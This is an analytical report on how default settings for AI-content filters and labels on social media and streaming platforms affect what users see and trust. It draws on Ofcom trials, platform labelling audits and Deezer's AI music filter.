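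The low default contribution rate weakens the long-run effect of automatic enrolment on savings. Econlib's *nudge and stuck* (2011) quotes a later version of the same paper, which mentions simulations in which automatic enrolment could lower total savings after only a few years. If 86% of staff contribute an average of 4.4% of their pay under automatic enrolment, the company-wide average is roughly 3.8%. Under opt-in, 37% of staff contributing 7.4% gives only about 2.7%, but once membership reaches 61% at an average of 7.2%, the figure rises to about 4.4%. Average contributions are therefore higher under automatic enrolment at first, but can be lower later unless people move off the low default rate.

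People seem to move off a default slowly, though the evidence is anecdotal. Madrian and Shea mention two other employers with automatic enrolment. At Freddie Mac, 65% of those enrolled were still on the default contribution rate after about a year, and at Southland Corporation 80% of employees were after two years. The figures come from different companies, so they can't show a trend, but neither suggests that people soon switch to the rate they would have picked.

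An AI filter could follow the same course. If the filter is off by default, some irritated viewers will eventually find the control and choose its strongest setting. If a mild filter is on by default, the same viewers may see just enough improvement to stop looking. A four-week trial on new accounts would measure the gap between the two defaults near its widest and miss any later narrowing.

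## What happens when the default is a content setting

The closest evidence on AI filters comes from filters for other kinds of content. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, has run several experiments in which people used a mock social media platform that let them choose how much violent, hateful or misleading content to see. Platforms have also released a few figures on how many users leave a feed or safety setting unchanged. None of these experiments randomised the default of an AI filter, so a forecast for one must rely on evidence about settings that people may care about more, or less, than they care about AI.

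### A question on the sign-up screen

*How does the design of social media content controls shape users' choice?* (Shakhina, Skotida and colleagues, 2025) describes the main trial, which Ofcom ran in late 2023 with the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company. The researchers recruited 3,500 UK adults to join a mock platform called WeConnect. During sign-up, participants chose between "All content types" and "Reduced sensitive content", and then browsed 24 posts. People on the full setting saw 12 sensitive posts. People on the reduced setting still saw two, because the researchers assumed a real filter would miss some.

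Participants each saw one of five versions of the sign-up process, assigned at random. When nothing was pre-selected, 24.4% chose the reduced setting, compared with 14.9% when "All content types" was pre-selected. The screens were otherwise the same, so the pre-selected option accounts for the drop of 9.5 percentage points. Some participants seem to have noticed that they were being steered. When asked whether the platform had presented the choice with their best interests in mind, 73% of those who saw the pre-selected option agreed, against 78% of those who didn't.

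Another version listed examples of sensitive content on the screen instead of behind a "Learn more" link, and 29.4% of people who saw it chose the reduced setting. Only five people in the group that had just the link clicked it. The researchers treated the first choice as an exploratory outcome and did not correct it for multiple comparisons. The default's effect is large enough to survive a correction, but the effect of the examples might not be. An effect from examples is still plausible, and it matters for AI settings because "AI" covers more varied content than "sensitive" does. People may ask for less AI content if they think of faked war footage, but not if they think of a friend's retouched holiday photo.

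None of the five versions had the reduced setting pre-selected. The Behavioural Insights Team tested that separately with 700 more adults, who all saw the same screen. Ofcom's *Behavioural insights to empower social media users* (2024) reports that about 42% kept the reduced setting. The other 58% changed it before seeing any posts.

The formula in the previous section turns the 15% and 42% into an effect size:

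d = 2 arcsin(√0.42) − 2 arcsin(√0.15) = 1.41 − 0.80 = 0.61

Both this and the 27-point gap are close to the averages in the 2019 meta-analysis. The match is limited evidence, though, because the 15% and the 42% come from different trials. People were not randomly assigned between the two defaults, and the 700 extra participants may have differed from the original 3,500. Sampling error alone gives the 42% a margin of nearly four points either way. Shakhina and colleagues also report a d of −0.34, but it compares the "All content types" default with no default and uses a different scale. The arcsine formula gives −0.24 for the same comparison.

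For sensitive content, the active-choice figure of 24% was closer to the 15% under the filter-off default than to the 42% under the filter-on default, so the filter-on default gave more people a setting they would not have picked. For AI content, the filter-on default could be the closer match if most people would ask for less of it.

Children responded similarly, from a higher starting point. In the Behavioural Insights Team's *Testing user controls with children* (2025), 2,403 people aged 13 to 17 signed up to a mock video platform and chose between "Show all content types" and "Don't recommend harmful content". With nothing pre-selected, 51% chose the restricted option. That rose to 69% when the platform pre-selected it. Ofcom's *Boosting Children's Safety Online* (2025) highlights this comparison, but the screen with the default also listed the options in the opposite order. Among participants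 who saw the new order without a default, 54% chose the restricted option, so the default itself probably added about 15 percentage points.

Of the children who stayed with the pre-selected option, 14% said they did so because it was pre-selected and 9% said they chose at random. Those who rejected it mostly wanted to see what the platform had, or knew they could change the setting later. One child said of the restricted option, "It's for babies if you turn it on." An AI filter is less likely to embarrass a teenager, but some people may still see a protective default as a judgement on them.

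The team also tested a message saying that harmful content would remain on the platform but would not appear in the child's feed. With the message, 63% of children kept the default, compared with 69% without it. The difference was only marginally significant and came from boys, whose rate fell from 68% to 55%. A reassuring sentence beside a filter-on default may therefore lead fewer people to accept it, so a platform would need to test the sentence along with the default.

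### Keeping a choice and keeping a default

After participants in the adult trial had browsed the feed, WeConnect asked whether they wanted to keep their setting or change it. Either answer took one click. In the group with no default, 87% kept their choice. Shakhina and colleagues had expected more people to change their setting in the group that saw "All content types" pre-selected, but 87% of that group kept their choice too.

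Across all five groups, 320 people moved from the full setting to the reduced one and 111 moved the other way, roughly one in eight people on each setting. People most often moved to the reduced setting because they had seen upsetting content, while those who moved to the full setting were mostly curious about what would change.

These figures measure whether people stick with an answer they have already given, not whether they keep a default. In the extra group of 700, about 85% kept their choice when asked again, but only 42% of them had accepted the default at sign-up.

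Even specialists confuse the two. Ofcom's *Protective defaults for social media platforms* (2026) says that 88% kept their "initial default" in the adult trial, but that figure covers everyone who kept their first choice, including people who never had a default. *Adults and Under 18s Trial* (2026), the technical report by Verian, the research company that ran Ofcom's latest trial, treats the 85% as the share of adults likely to end with protective settings on. A platform that used that number to plan a filter-on default would expect twice as many people to have the filter on as the experiment found.

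Ofcom suggests that so few people changed their minds because they may not care much about the setting, or because neither option may be what they want. Its later trial of more than 3,650 UK adults, *Unlocking choice* (2025), supports the second explanation. When the screen offered more granular choices, more than seven in ten participants used the controls to reduce sensitive content. Changing the wording made no difference. Visual cues led more people to choose safer settings, but participants sometimes found them less trustworthy.

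The seven in ten and the earlier 24% come from different trials and may not count the same thing, but a difference this large suggests that many people who refuse a single "reduced" option would accept less content in some categories. For AI content, this favours Pinterest's separate switches over TikTok's single slider. A platform that offers only one control could underestimate how many users want less of some AI content.

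### A setting in a menu

Most people with an existing account never see a sign-up question. Ofcom's second adult trial, which ran from December 2023 to January 2024 with 3,602 participants, came closer to their situation. The default setting showed all content types, and everyone went straight to the feed, where half the posts were sensitive. They could change the setting by clicking a gear icon. One group saw no reminder, and the other four saw a pop-up that suggested checking the setting.

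Without a pop-up, 4% of participants checked their setting and 2% finished on the reduced setting. With a pop-up, 17% to 23% checked, depending on the wording, and 7% to 13% finished on the reduced setting. The most effective wording stressed that checking took only two steps. Pop-ups that appeared after someone had disliked a sensitive post worked better than those that appeared near the start of the feed.

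These results probably overstate how effective the pop-ups are. Before browsing, participants had to practise liking, disliking and reposting, and they then interacted with the feed far more than people in the sign-up trial did. Even so, only 33% to 45% remembered seeing the pop-up.

| What people met on the mock platform | Share with the reduced setting |
|---|---|
| All content set in advance, control behind an icon, no pop-up | 2% at the end |
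| All content set in advance, with a pop-up suggesting a check | 7% to 13% at the end |
| Sign-up question, all content pre-selected | 15% at sign-up |
| Sign-up question, nothing pre-selected | 24% at sign-up |
| Sign-up question, reduced setting pre-selected | 42% at sign-up |
| Reduced setting in advance, control behind an icon | Not tested |

A platform would need the missing result before switching on an AI filter for existing users. If people opened the menu as rarely as they did in Ofcom's trial, at least 96% would keep the reduced setting. The gap between the two defaults would then be about 94 percentage points, compared with 27 when people saw a question at sign-up, so a default decides the outcome for far fewer people when they notice it.

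The 96% could be too high. Ofcom found that people more willing to take risks with content were more likely to check their settings, and it suggests that annoyance at restrictions may motivate people to check as much as dislike of sensitive posts does. Participants also had only a few minutes with the platform, while real users have months to hear about a filter and look for it.

Evidence from a live platform also suggests that few people change a default. In February 2016 Twitter began ranking posts in users' timelines by algorithm, and users could switch the ranking off. About eleven weeks later, on Twitter's 2016 Q1 earnings call, chief executive Jack Dorsey told investors that people loved the new timeline, "with less than 2% opting out". The Register's *Honestly though, Twitter can't do anything right* (2016) said the figure meant that only 2% could work out how to opt out.

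The 2% figure fits both readings. Dorsey did not say whether it was a share of all users or only of those who knew about the option, and Twitter had no comparison group that started with the ranking off. Fortune (2016) pointed to the same problem on Facebook, where many users kept the filtered news feed because the setting to turn it off was hard to find, and many more did not know that Facebook filtered the feed.

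Ofcom's second trial shows that the settings people end up with can differ widely from what they say they want. At the end, 49% of participants said they were usually comfortable seeing reduced sensitive content, and 39% said they were usually comfortable seeing all content types. Yet at least 87% of those who had seen a pop-up, and 98% of those who hadn't, finished on all content. The survey answer probably overstates demand for the reduced setting, since only 24% chose it at sign-up when nothing was pre-selected. Many people who left the setting alone also said they were curious about what was on the platform. Still, both the 49% and the 24% are far higher than the 2% who switched to the reduced setting without a pop-up.

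### People who look and change nothing

People who notice a default do not always change it. In the trial that Ofcom published in July 2026, 3,201 adults and 5,717 children aged 13 to 17 browsed a mock feed with nine protective settings switched on. These limited who could see a person's location, find their profile or send them messages. After the sixth post, a pop-up told participants that their settings had been updated and invited them to review the settings.

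About three-quarters opened the settings, and 92% of them left all nine protections on. Verian reports that, including people who never opened the settings, 94.2% of adults, 93.8% of 16- and 17-year-olds and 94.2% of 13- to 15-year-olds finished with every protection on. Warnings and extra confirmation steps made no significant difference, partly because so few people tried to change anything.

Every participant started with the protections on, so these retention rates cannot show how much the default affected their choices. The researchers also made the pop-up hard to ignore by hiding its close button for five seconds, which may explain why so many people reviewed their settings.

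The survey afterwards gives a reason to doubt that people kept the protections because they agreed with them. About 46% of adults said that on real social media they wanted to allow messages from people they weren't connected with, but only about 2% changed a messaging setting in the trial. Among adults who left the messaging protections on, 45% wanted to allow such messages. Some may not have understood what they were keeping, since only 35% correctly interpreted an example from all three groups of settings. The mock platform also had no messaging, so participants lost nothing by keeping the protections.

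That probably explains much of the difference between the 92% here and the 42% who accepted the reduced setting at sign-up. Both groups saw the default and could easily change it, but a content setting, like an AI filter, changes the posts a person is about to see. The 42% is therefore the better guide to a filter-on default that users can see, and the 94% is likely much too optimistic.

A warning that covers a single post until the viewer taps to reveal it is another default that people notice. Facebook said in April 2020 that about 95% of the time, people who saw its warnings on false claims about Covid-19 did not go on to view the original content. That figure doesn't show how much the default mattered, because people scroll past most posts anyway and Facebook gave no figure for similar posts without a cover. The warning also said that fact-checkers had disputed the post, which gave people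 much more reason not to look than a cover that said only "made with AI" would.

Ofcom's *Default effects and alert messages* (2023), a randomised trial, gives better evidence that covering or skipping content changes what people see. In the trial, 2,800 adults used a mock video platform that either played or skipped videos flagged as harmful unless the user intervened. According to Ofcom's later summary, significantly more people avoided the harmful videos when the platform skipped them automatically. When the videos played automatically, a similar number of people skipped overall, but many more watched part of a harmful video first. This means that a "skip" button on each AI video is not equivalent to a filter that skips AI videos by default.

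### Why Meta's 97% says little about defaults

The most useful retention figure from a live platform seems to come from Meta, which places everyone aged 13 to 17 in Teen Accounts that limit who can contact them and what content they see. Meta's *Understanding the Lawsuits Regarding Social Media and Teen Mental Health* reports that 97% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 in the United States have kept these restrictions.

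A 14-year-old who wants to loosen the restrictions needs a parent's permission. The 97% therefore includes teenagers who are content with the settings, never thought about them, didn't want to ask or had parents who refused. It reflects the permission rule more than the tendency to keep a default. In the trial with children, where nobody needed permission, 31% turned down the restricted setting during sign-up.

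The figure can also leave out teenagers who avoid the restrictions by claiming to be adults. Meta says it uses AI to find these accounts and restrict them, but it can't count the ones it doesn't find. A figure for 16- and 17-year-olds would be more informative, because they can loosen many of the settings without a parent, but Meta's page doesn't include one.

Even that figure would not cover the content setting, which is the closest part of Teen Accounts to an AI filter. Meta models the setting on film ratings for ages 13 and over, and users under 18 need a parent's permission to leave it. Manila Bulletin's *Meta rolls out new teen protections globally across Instagram, Facebook and Messenger* (2026) reports that Meta extended the setting to Facebook and Messenger worldwide in June 2026. Any retention rate Meta publishes for these apps will have the same flaw.

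### When a company moves everyone at once

Platforms can also change a default for people who already have accounts. In February 2024 Meta said that Instagram and Threads would stop recommending political content from accounts that a user didn't follow. Users who wanted the recommendations had to remove the limit in their settings. Many learned about the limit only weeks later, when other users posted instructions for removing it. In January 2025 Meta began recommending political content again, with a new middle setting as the default and options to see less or more.

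Meta's default limit on political recommendations is the closest precedent for a filter-on default for AI content on a large platform. Meta introduced it for existing users without asking them, in a menu that few had reason to open, so for forecasting purposes it counts as an unnoticed default. Someone who did nothing between 2023 and 2025 had political recommendations, lost them and got them back, and would have counted as keeping the default at every stage.

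Two large experiments show how a feed setting affects people who stay on it. In a study published in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to randomly assign consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not change significantly.

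Germain Gauthier and colleagues ran a seven-week experiment on X in 2023. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more engaged and shifted towards more conservative positions on some political questions. Users who moved the other way did not shift back. The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after leaving the algorithmic feed.

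The default for an AI filter could have a similar lasting effect. If a platform recommends AI content for two years and then switches a filter on, users will still follow the AI accounts they found, and posts from those accounts may keep appearing unless the filter also covers followed accounts. A trial on new accounts would miss this, because new users have not followed anyone yet. Neither experiment measured how many people would leave a feed on their own, so they add nothing to the retention estimates.

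### A starting forecast for an AI filter

The best starting estimate is that about 2% of users will change a default in a settings menu, the figure from both Ofcom's unprompted group and Twitter. Publicity or strong feelings about AI could raise that share. A well-timed pop-up could raise it to about 10%, and a platform could follow Ofcom's approach by showing one after a user marks an AI video as "not interested".

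A platform that asks about AI content at sign-up should first find out how many people choose to see less of it when nothing is pre-selected, then adjust that figure up or down for the default it plans to use. In the adult trials, pre-selecting all content lowered choice of the reduced setting by a d of about 0.24, and pre-selecting the reduced setting raised it by about 0.38. If half of new users would choose to see less AI content with nothing pre-selected, the same shifts would give about 38% with the filter on under a filter-off default and about 69% under a filter-on default. The children's trial offers a rough check, since 51% chose the restricted option when nothing was pre-selected and 69% had it when it was pre-selected.

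The shifts may not carry over exactly to real use. People in paid experiments know the feed will end in a few minutes, and Ofcom is more confident in the differences between its groups than in the exact percentages.

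## Working out what people will see under each default

A retention rate gives the share of people who have a filter on, but not how much AI content still reaches them. That also depends on how many AI posts the platform has marked and how many of the marked posts the filter removes. If the filter replaces each post it removes with a human-made one, the average is:

AI posts seen = AI posts × (1 − coverage × filter strength × share of users with the filter on)

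Filter strength is the share of marked posts that the filter removes. Because the last three terms are multiplied together, a low value for one limits the effect of the other two. Silverman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *Good news on the AI slop front. No, really!*, welcomed TikTok's control but saw a weakness in two of the terms. They expected only the savviest users to find "relatively hidden toggles" and warned that filters need far more reliable detection and labelling than platforms had.

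### How much AI content platforms mark

Researchers measure coverage in two ways. Some upload their own AI-made files and count how many the platform labels. Others collect posts already on the platform, judge by eye which are AI-made, and check those for labels.

Indicator, Silverman and Mantzarlis's publication, used the first method in October 2025. It posted 516 AI images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. Indicator ran a second test in March 2026 with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and every platform except Instagram had improved. The table shows those results alongside results from the upload test that Rijsbosch and colleagues, from Maastricht University and the University of St. Gallen, ran in September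 with ten tools.

| Platform | Labelled by March 2026 test (Indicator) | Labelled by September 2026 test (Rijsbosch and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| YouTube | About 50% | 63% (5 of 8) |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |

Changes to the AI generators may partly explain Instagram's jump in labelling. In March, Meta did not seem to be attaching Content Credentials to files from its own tool. By September, its test image carried AI metadata, and Instagram labelled that image along with all four files from Google and OpenAI. But the September test used only one account and 17 files, and Indicator had found that even the device used for the upload affected the result. Labelling also varied by app. Instagram and X labelled both OpenAI files,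 while TikTok labelled neither.

Upload tests overstate how much AI content platforms label, because the test files come straight from the generator with their signals intact. Coverage of posts already in circulation tends to be lower. In June 2025 *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland. About a quarter of TikTok's results contained AI imagery, and about half of those disclosed it. On Instagram, 3 of the 13 results with AI imagery disclosed it. The study counted AI hashtags in captions as disclosure, so a filter that reads only the platform's own labels would have caught fewer posts.

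In the August 2026 sample, a third of the deepfakes found under news terms were labelled. The rate ranged from 20% to 50% across the four platforms, though each figure is based on few posts. Labelling was much more common among posts found under terms such as "madewithai", perhaps because people who advertise their use of AI also tend to turn on the label.

Across all the AI posts in that sample, 58% had either a platform label or a visible mark in the picture. Six posts had a mark but no label and no caption mentioning AI, so platform labels covered at most about 54%. A fifth of the sample came from searches for AI terms, which probably raised that figure. A reasonable round estimate of label coverage is 50% for a mixed feed, though a third is closer for realistic fakes about the news.

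These audits count posts, but exposure depends on views. The deepfakes in the 2026 sample had a median of 160,000 views but an average of 8 million, so a few deepfakes accounted for most of the views. Suppose a platform marks nine AI clips with 10,000 views each and misses a tenth clip with 910,000 views. Its coverage is 90% by posts but 9% by views, and the formula should use the 9%.

When a label appears also affects how many people see it. Rijsbosch and colleagues checked their uploads after 24 hours, but a clip that spreads within an afternoon may have reached most of its audience by then. A label added the next morning improves the audit result but does little for people who have already seen the clip.

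### An invented feed

Suppose a feed has 1,000 posts, 200 of them AI-made, and the platform has marked 100 of the AI posts. Its filter replaces 80% of marked posts with human-made ones. Someone would see 200 AI posts with the filter off and 120 with it on: the 100 that the platform didn't mark and 20 marked posts that the filter let through.

The average over all users then depends on how many have the filter on. The table uses the shares from the previous section, which come from Ofcom's trials of a sensitive-content setting, and an assumption that 2% of people change a setting in a menu.

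| Where the setting is | Default | Share with the filter on | AI posts seen, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a settings menu | Filter off | 2% | 198 |
| On the sign-up screen | Filter off | 15% | 188 |
| On the sign-up screen | Active choice | 24% | 181 |
| On the sign-up screen | Filter on | 42% | 166 |
| In a settings menu | Filter on | 98% | 122 |

Switching the default changes the average by 22 posts when people see the question and by 77 when they don't. A platform that wanted to cut AI content quickly would do best to turn the filter on without asking.

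None of the defaults brings the average below 120 AI posts. Even if everyone had a perfect filter on, they would still see 100, because the platform hasn't marked those posts. Marking more AI posts would lower the average further. If the platform marked 80% of them, the filter-on default in a menu would bring the average down to 75. If it marked only a third, as with the deepfakes in the audit, the average would be 148.

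The averages also may not match what any user sees. Under the filter-on default at sign-up, the average is 166 AI posts, but 42% of users see 120 and 58% see 200. Different settings can produce nearly the same average. If a "show fewer" setting removed only 20% of marked posts and 98% of people kept it, nearly everyone would see about 180, the same as the average under active choice. Those users would notice no change, whereas under active choice a quarter of users would see 40% fewer AI posts. A platform that reports only the average would miss this difference.

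Two assumptions make these numbers better than they would be in a real feed. One is that human-made posts replace the filtered ones. A recommendation system is more likely to show the next posts in its ranking, and some of those will be AI posts that nobody has marked. If the replacements come from the same mix and pass through the same filter, a person with the filter on sees about 130 AI posts instead of 120.

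The calculation also assumes that every feed starts with the same amount of AI content. People who look for a filter are probably those most annoyed by their feeds. If the 2% who find the control each had 600 AI posts in their feeds, the filter would remove 240 of them per person, a large benefit that would barely change the average across all users. An evaluation of a filter-off default should therefore report results for the people who turned the filter on as well as the overall figure.

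### How many labels people notice

The sum for labels has the same form:

AI posts a viewer recognises from the label = AI posts × coverage × visibility × chance of being noticed

Visibility is the share of labels that a viewer can see without tapping.

The chance that people notice a label is the hardest term to estimate. MediaScience, an advertising research company, showed people AI-made video adverts with different kinds of notice. According to TV Technology's *AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance*, text in the first three seconds raised awareness that the advert was AI-generated by 28%, and text that stayed up throughout raised it by 36%. An icon raised it least, although 42% of respondents said they preferred the icon. ContentGrip's *AI disclosure labels show no downside in ad metrics, MediaScience study finds* gives 46% for text in the first three seconds and 40% for text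 in seconds four to six. These are apparently the shares of viewers who realised that AI had made the advert. Some of them would have guessed without any notice, so the shares who learned it from the text are smaller.

Memory of labels is weaker still. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 UK adults the same news article with either an agency photograph or a matching AI image, and varied whether the photograph was credited and the AI image labelled. Afterwards, participants were poor at recalling where the picture had come from. They read a single article and had more time for the picture than a feed allows.

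If a viewer has a 40% chance of noticing each visible label, which is probably generous for someone scrolling, they would recognise 40 of the 200 AI posts in the invented feed when every label is on the post itself, as on TikTok and X. They would recognise 33 at YouTube's 82% visibility and 24 at Instagram's 60%. They would scroll past the other 160 or more without noticing a label.

Hard-to-see labels can offset the benefit of labelling more posts. Instagram labelled 82% of the September uploads and X labelled 41%. But if 40% of Instagram's labels are out of sight, viewers could see a label on only about 49% of the uploads there, not far above X's 41%. This estimate is rough because the 40% comes from a different set of posts. Instagram could still make more labels visible, without better detection, by moving them from the description to the post.

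A filter also makes labels less useful to the people who turn it on. Without a filter, half of the 200 AI posts in the invented feed carry a label. With the filter on, 20 of the remaining 120 do, or one in six. The filter removes posts that viewers could have recognised as AI from their labels, so someone who has asked for less AI content gets fewer reminders that some is still there.

### Human work that gets marked

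Detection systems also mark human work as AI by mistake. Suppose the platform wrongly marks 2% of the 800 human-made posts in the feed. Those 16 posts bring the total marked to 116, so about one in seven marked posts is human work. The share of wrong marks rises as AI content gets rarer. In a feed with 50 AI posts, half of them marked, and 950 human posts, the same 2% error rate would wrongly mark 19 human posts, and 43% of all marks would be wrong.

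The 2026 audit offers some check on the 2%. Of the 323 posts that the annotators did not judge to be generated or manipulated, five had a platform label. If all five labels were mistakes, the error rate would be about 1.5%. Rijsbosch and colleagues suspect that some of the five were AI posts too well made for the annotators to spot, which would make the rate lower. Both figures are uncertain because the audit covered so few posts and platforms increasingly use classifiers.

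The share of views a post loses when it is wrongly marked depends almost entirely on the default. The filter removes 80% of marked posts for everyone who has it on. When the filter is in a menu and off by default, 2% of people have it on, so a wrongly marked post loses 1.6% of its potential views. At sign-up, the loss is 12% with the filter off by default and 34% with it on by default. When the filter is in a menu and on by default, the loss is 78%. An error rate that was tolerable for a label can therefore cause serious harm when the default changes, even though the detection system is the same.

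404 Media's *Pinterest Is Drowning in a Sea of AI Slop and Auto-Moderation* quotes an illustrator whose hand-drawn work Pinterest had tagged "AI modified" three times. Each appeal succeeded after 24 to 48 hours, but the tag then returned on new posts. Another artist, Min Zakuga, reported the tag on drawings 10 to 13 years old, which predate modern image generators. The illustrator sells prints as "100% hand-drawn", and so far the tag has undermined that claim. If Pinterest turned its AI filters on by default, they would also hide each mislabelled drawing from most of its potential viewers during the one or two days an appeal takes, when a new post needs them.

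A creator who correctly labels an AI-assisted film also loses 78% of potential viewers when the filter is on by default and the setting is in a menu, including many who never chose to avoid the film.

### What creators do about it

Creators respond to these losses, so coverage can change. In the invented feed, creators would have added about 40 of the 100 marks, going by their share on Instagram and TikTok. If half of those creators stopped disclosing and the platform caught none of their posts, coverage would fall to 40%, and a person with the filter on would see 136 AI posts instead of 120. If all of them stopped, that person would see 152.

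Whether they would stop is uncertain. In a small set of interviews for *Unspectacular Feed*, LeeYouk (2026) spoke to two creators. One made finance posts for an Instagram magazine and used AI to extend pictures to fit the layout. This creator had not disclosed the edits, partly because they seemed minor and partly for fear that viewers would assume the whole post was AI-made and scroll past. One person's worry is weak evidence of how creators in general behave. LeeYouk proposes recording which parts of an image AI changed and why. A filter could use that record to make finer distinctions than a single label allows, if creators were willing to fill it in.

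Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two studies in which people engaged less with posts that carried AI labels, and they note that this could discourage creators from disclosing AI use. The 2025 audit of TikTok, however, found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI posts. Creators who choose to label may differ from those who don't, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the label. Even if labels alone don't reduce engagement, a filter that is on by default would give creators a reason to hide AI use, because it would reduce views of labelled posts.

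A penalty for hiding it, such as the loss of recommendations under Meta's new rule, can push back. Consider a creator who gets all views from recommendations and cares only about reach. A disclosed post keeps the share 1 − (filter strength × share with the filter on). An undisclosed post keeps everything if the platform misses it and nothing if the platform catches it. Disclosure is the better bet when:

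chance of detection > filter strength × share of users with the filter on

If a menu filter is off by default, the right-hand side is 1.6%, so even weak detection makes honesty the better choice. If the filter is on by default, the right-hand side is 78%. Platforms labelled 61% of the test uploads in September, but most of those files had their signals intact, and someone determined to hide AI use would remove them. A penalty that works well when the filter is off by default could therefore fail when it is on.

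Without a penalty, hiding AI use always gives at least as much reach as disclosing it. A platform would need both stronger detection and a penalty before turning on its filter, or it would reward creators for evading the filter.

The formula leaves out other motives creators have, such as wanting to be open or fearing the loss of their account. It also overstates the risk of not labelling a post, because Meta lets creators restore it by adding the label later.

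The supply of AI posts can change too. Silverman and Mantzarlis hope that if enough people filter out AI content, the audience for slop will shrink and so will the incentive to make it. That would lower the 200 in the formula. But filters catch only the posts that the platform can mark, so a slop producer who learns to strip provenance signals keeps the whole audience. A strong filter with weak detection would most likely lead to somewhat less AI content, with a larger share of it unmarked.

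### Deezer's experience

The French music service Deezer has used something close to the strictest default for almost two years. Since January 2025 it has used its own software to detect fully AI-generated tracks and keep them out of algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists, and since June 2025 it has tagged them for listeners. In the formula's terms, the filter covers only recommendations, removes everything marked and is on for every user.

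Coverage appears to be high as well. According to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), its detector misses about 2 in every 1,000 fully AI-generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in every 10,000 human-made ones. At that rate, the 800 human posts in the invented feed would produce fewer than 0.1 wrong marks instead of 16. Music is an easier case than video in a social feed. The detector looks for traces that particular generators leave in the sound, and the figures leave out AI-assisted work, which is harder to classify. Deezer also tags albums rather than single tracks to reduce errors further.

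Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) reports that the service was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day by October 2026, more than half of all new music on peak days. These tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams, which Deezer attributes to keeping them out of recommendations.

Other things could explain much of the gap. Deliveries count only new tracks, whereas streams cover everything ever released, and most listening goes to songs people already know. Even if listeners and the algorithm treated AI tracks like any others, a large number of obscure new songs would get a small share of plays. It would be fairer to compare plays per track for AI and human tracks delivered since 2025.

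Because of fraud, stream counts overstate how much people listen to AI music. Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that bots or similar schemes played them to collect royalties, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue. If 85% were fraudulent, genuine listening to AI music would be only about 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. Many of the uploaded tracks may never have been meant for people to hear, so keeping them out of recommendations would have had little effect on their makers.

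Demand may also be low. Apple Music's vice-president Oliver Schusser said in April 2026 that more than a third of the tracks delivered to the service were "100% AI" but that they made up less than 0.5% of listening, AppleInsider reports. Apple was not showing its AI metadata to listeners then, according to 9to5Mac, and it removes AI songs whose plays come mostly from manipulation. Its figure is therefore close to Deezer's once Deezer's fraudulent streams are excluded. Neither outlet says whether Apple holds AI tracks back from recommendations. If it doesn't, Deezer's filter may have changed listening much less than the gap between uploads and streams suggests. Deezer could test this by recommending AI tracks to a random group of users and comparing their streams with everyone else's.

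Listeners' beliefs about their own exposure can't replace such a count. In a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, Deezer (2026) and the polling company Ipsos found that 74% of music streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Yet of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October, nearly 57% brought at least one such track with them. The two groups are different, and one track in a library of thousands was enough to count, so the figures don't prove that most of the 74% are wrong. But they suggest that many people would see no need for a filter that would change what they hear.

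Before the end of 2026, Deezer plans to add a switch, off by default, that removes AI tracks, albums and artists from search results. In the 2026 survey, 41% of streaming users said they would like to filter out fully AI-generated music, down from 45% the year before. If Deezer puts the switch in a menu and its users behave like those in Ofcom's trial, closer to 2% will have it on. As described, the switch acts on search, so an AI track in an imported playlist would presumably still play, even though Deezer promises to take AI music out of the listening experience "completely".

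## How each default changes what people trust

Default settings determine which viewers see AI labels, and labels affect how people judge both the labelled posts and the posts around them. Showing someone 100 labelled AI posts instead of 20 therefore changes how they judge the rest of their feed, as well as how much AI content they see.

Trust here covers four separate judgements: whether a labelled post is accurate, whether an unlabelled post is genuine, whether a person who admits using AI is reliable, and whether the platform's labels can be trusted. A label can raise one of these and lower another. Researchers have studied belief in labelled posts far more than trust in platforms.

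### Posts that carry a label

An AI label makes people slightly less likely to believe a post, even if the post is accurate. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*) tested this on 3,861 British adults from a panel recruited through random postal addresses, which represents the public better than a sample of online volunteers. Participants read an article about universal basic income laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with a sentence saying ChatGPT had generated it. Those readers rated the article 0.163 points less accurate on a five-point scale, about 4% of the scale's range. They were also slightly less interested in the policy, but no less likely to support it.

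Unfamiliarity with AI probably explains part of this. Half the participants read a short explanation of generative AI before the article, and the label's effect was 0.16 points smaller among them, which implies a penalty of roughly 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it. The study ran in mid-2024, when about half of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI. The public knows more now, so today's penalty may be closer to the smaller figure.

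The wording of a label also affects how much people believe a post. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared labels that describe how an image was made with labels that warn of harm. In two experiments in late 2023, 7,579 Americans each saw one social media post with an image that journalists or fact-checkers had already found to be AI-generated and misleading. In the first experiment, a small "AI-Generated" banner lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, and a "Manipulated" banner lowered it by 0.27. In the second, a banner saying that AI had generated the image and that it could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34, which would move someone from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 37th.

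The plain "AI-Generated" banner did not measurably change people's stated willingness to share, like or comment on the post. In the first experiment, all three banners that did not mention AI reduced stated willingness to share. Most platforms use wording close to "AI-generated", so their labels may leave viewers a little more sceptical of a fake but just as likely to share it.

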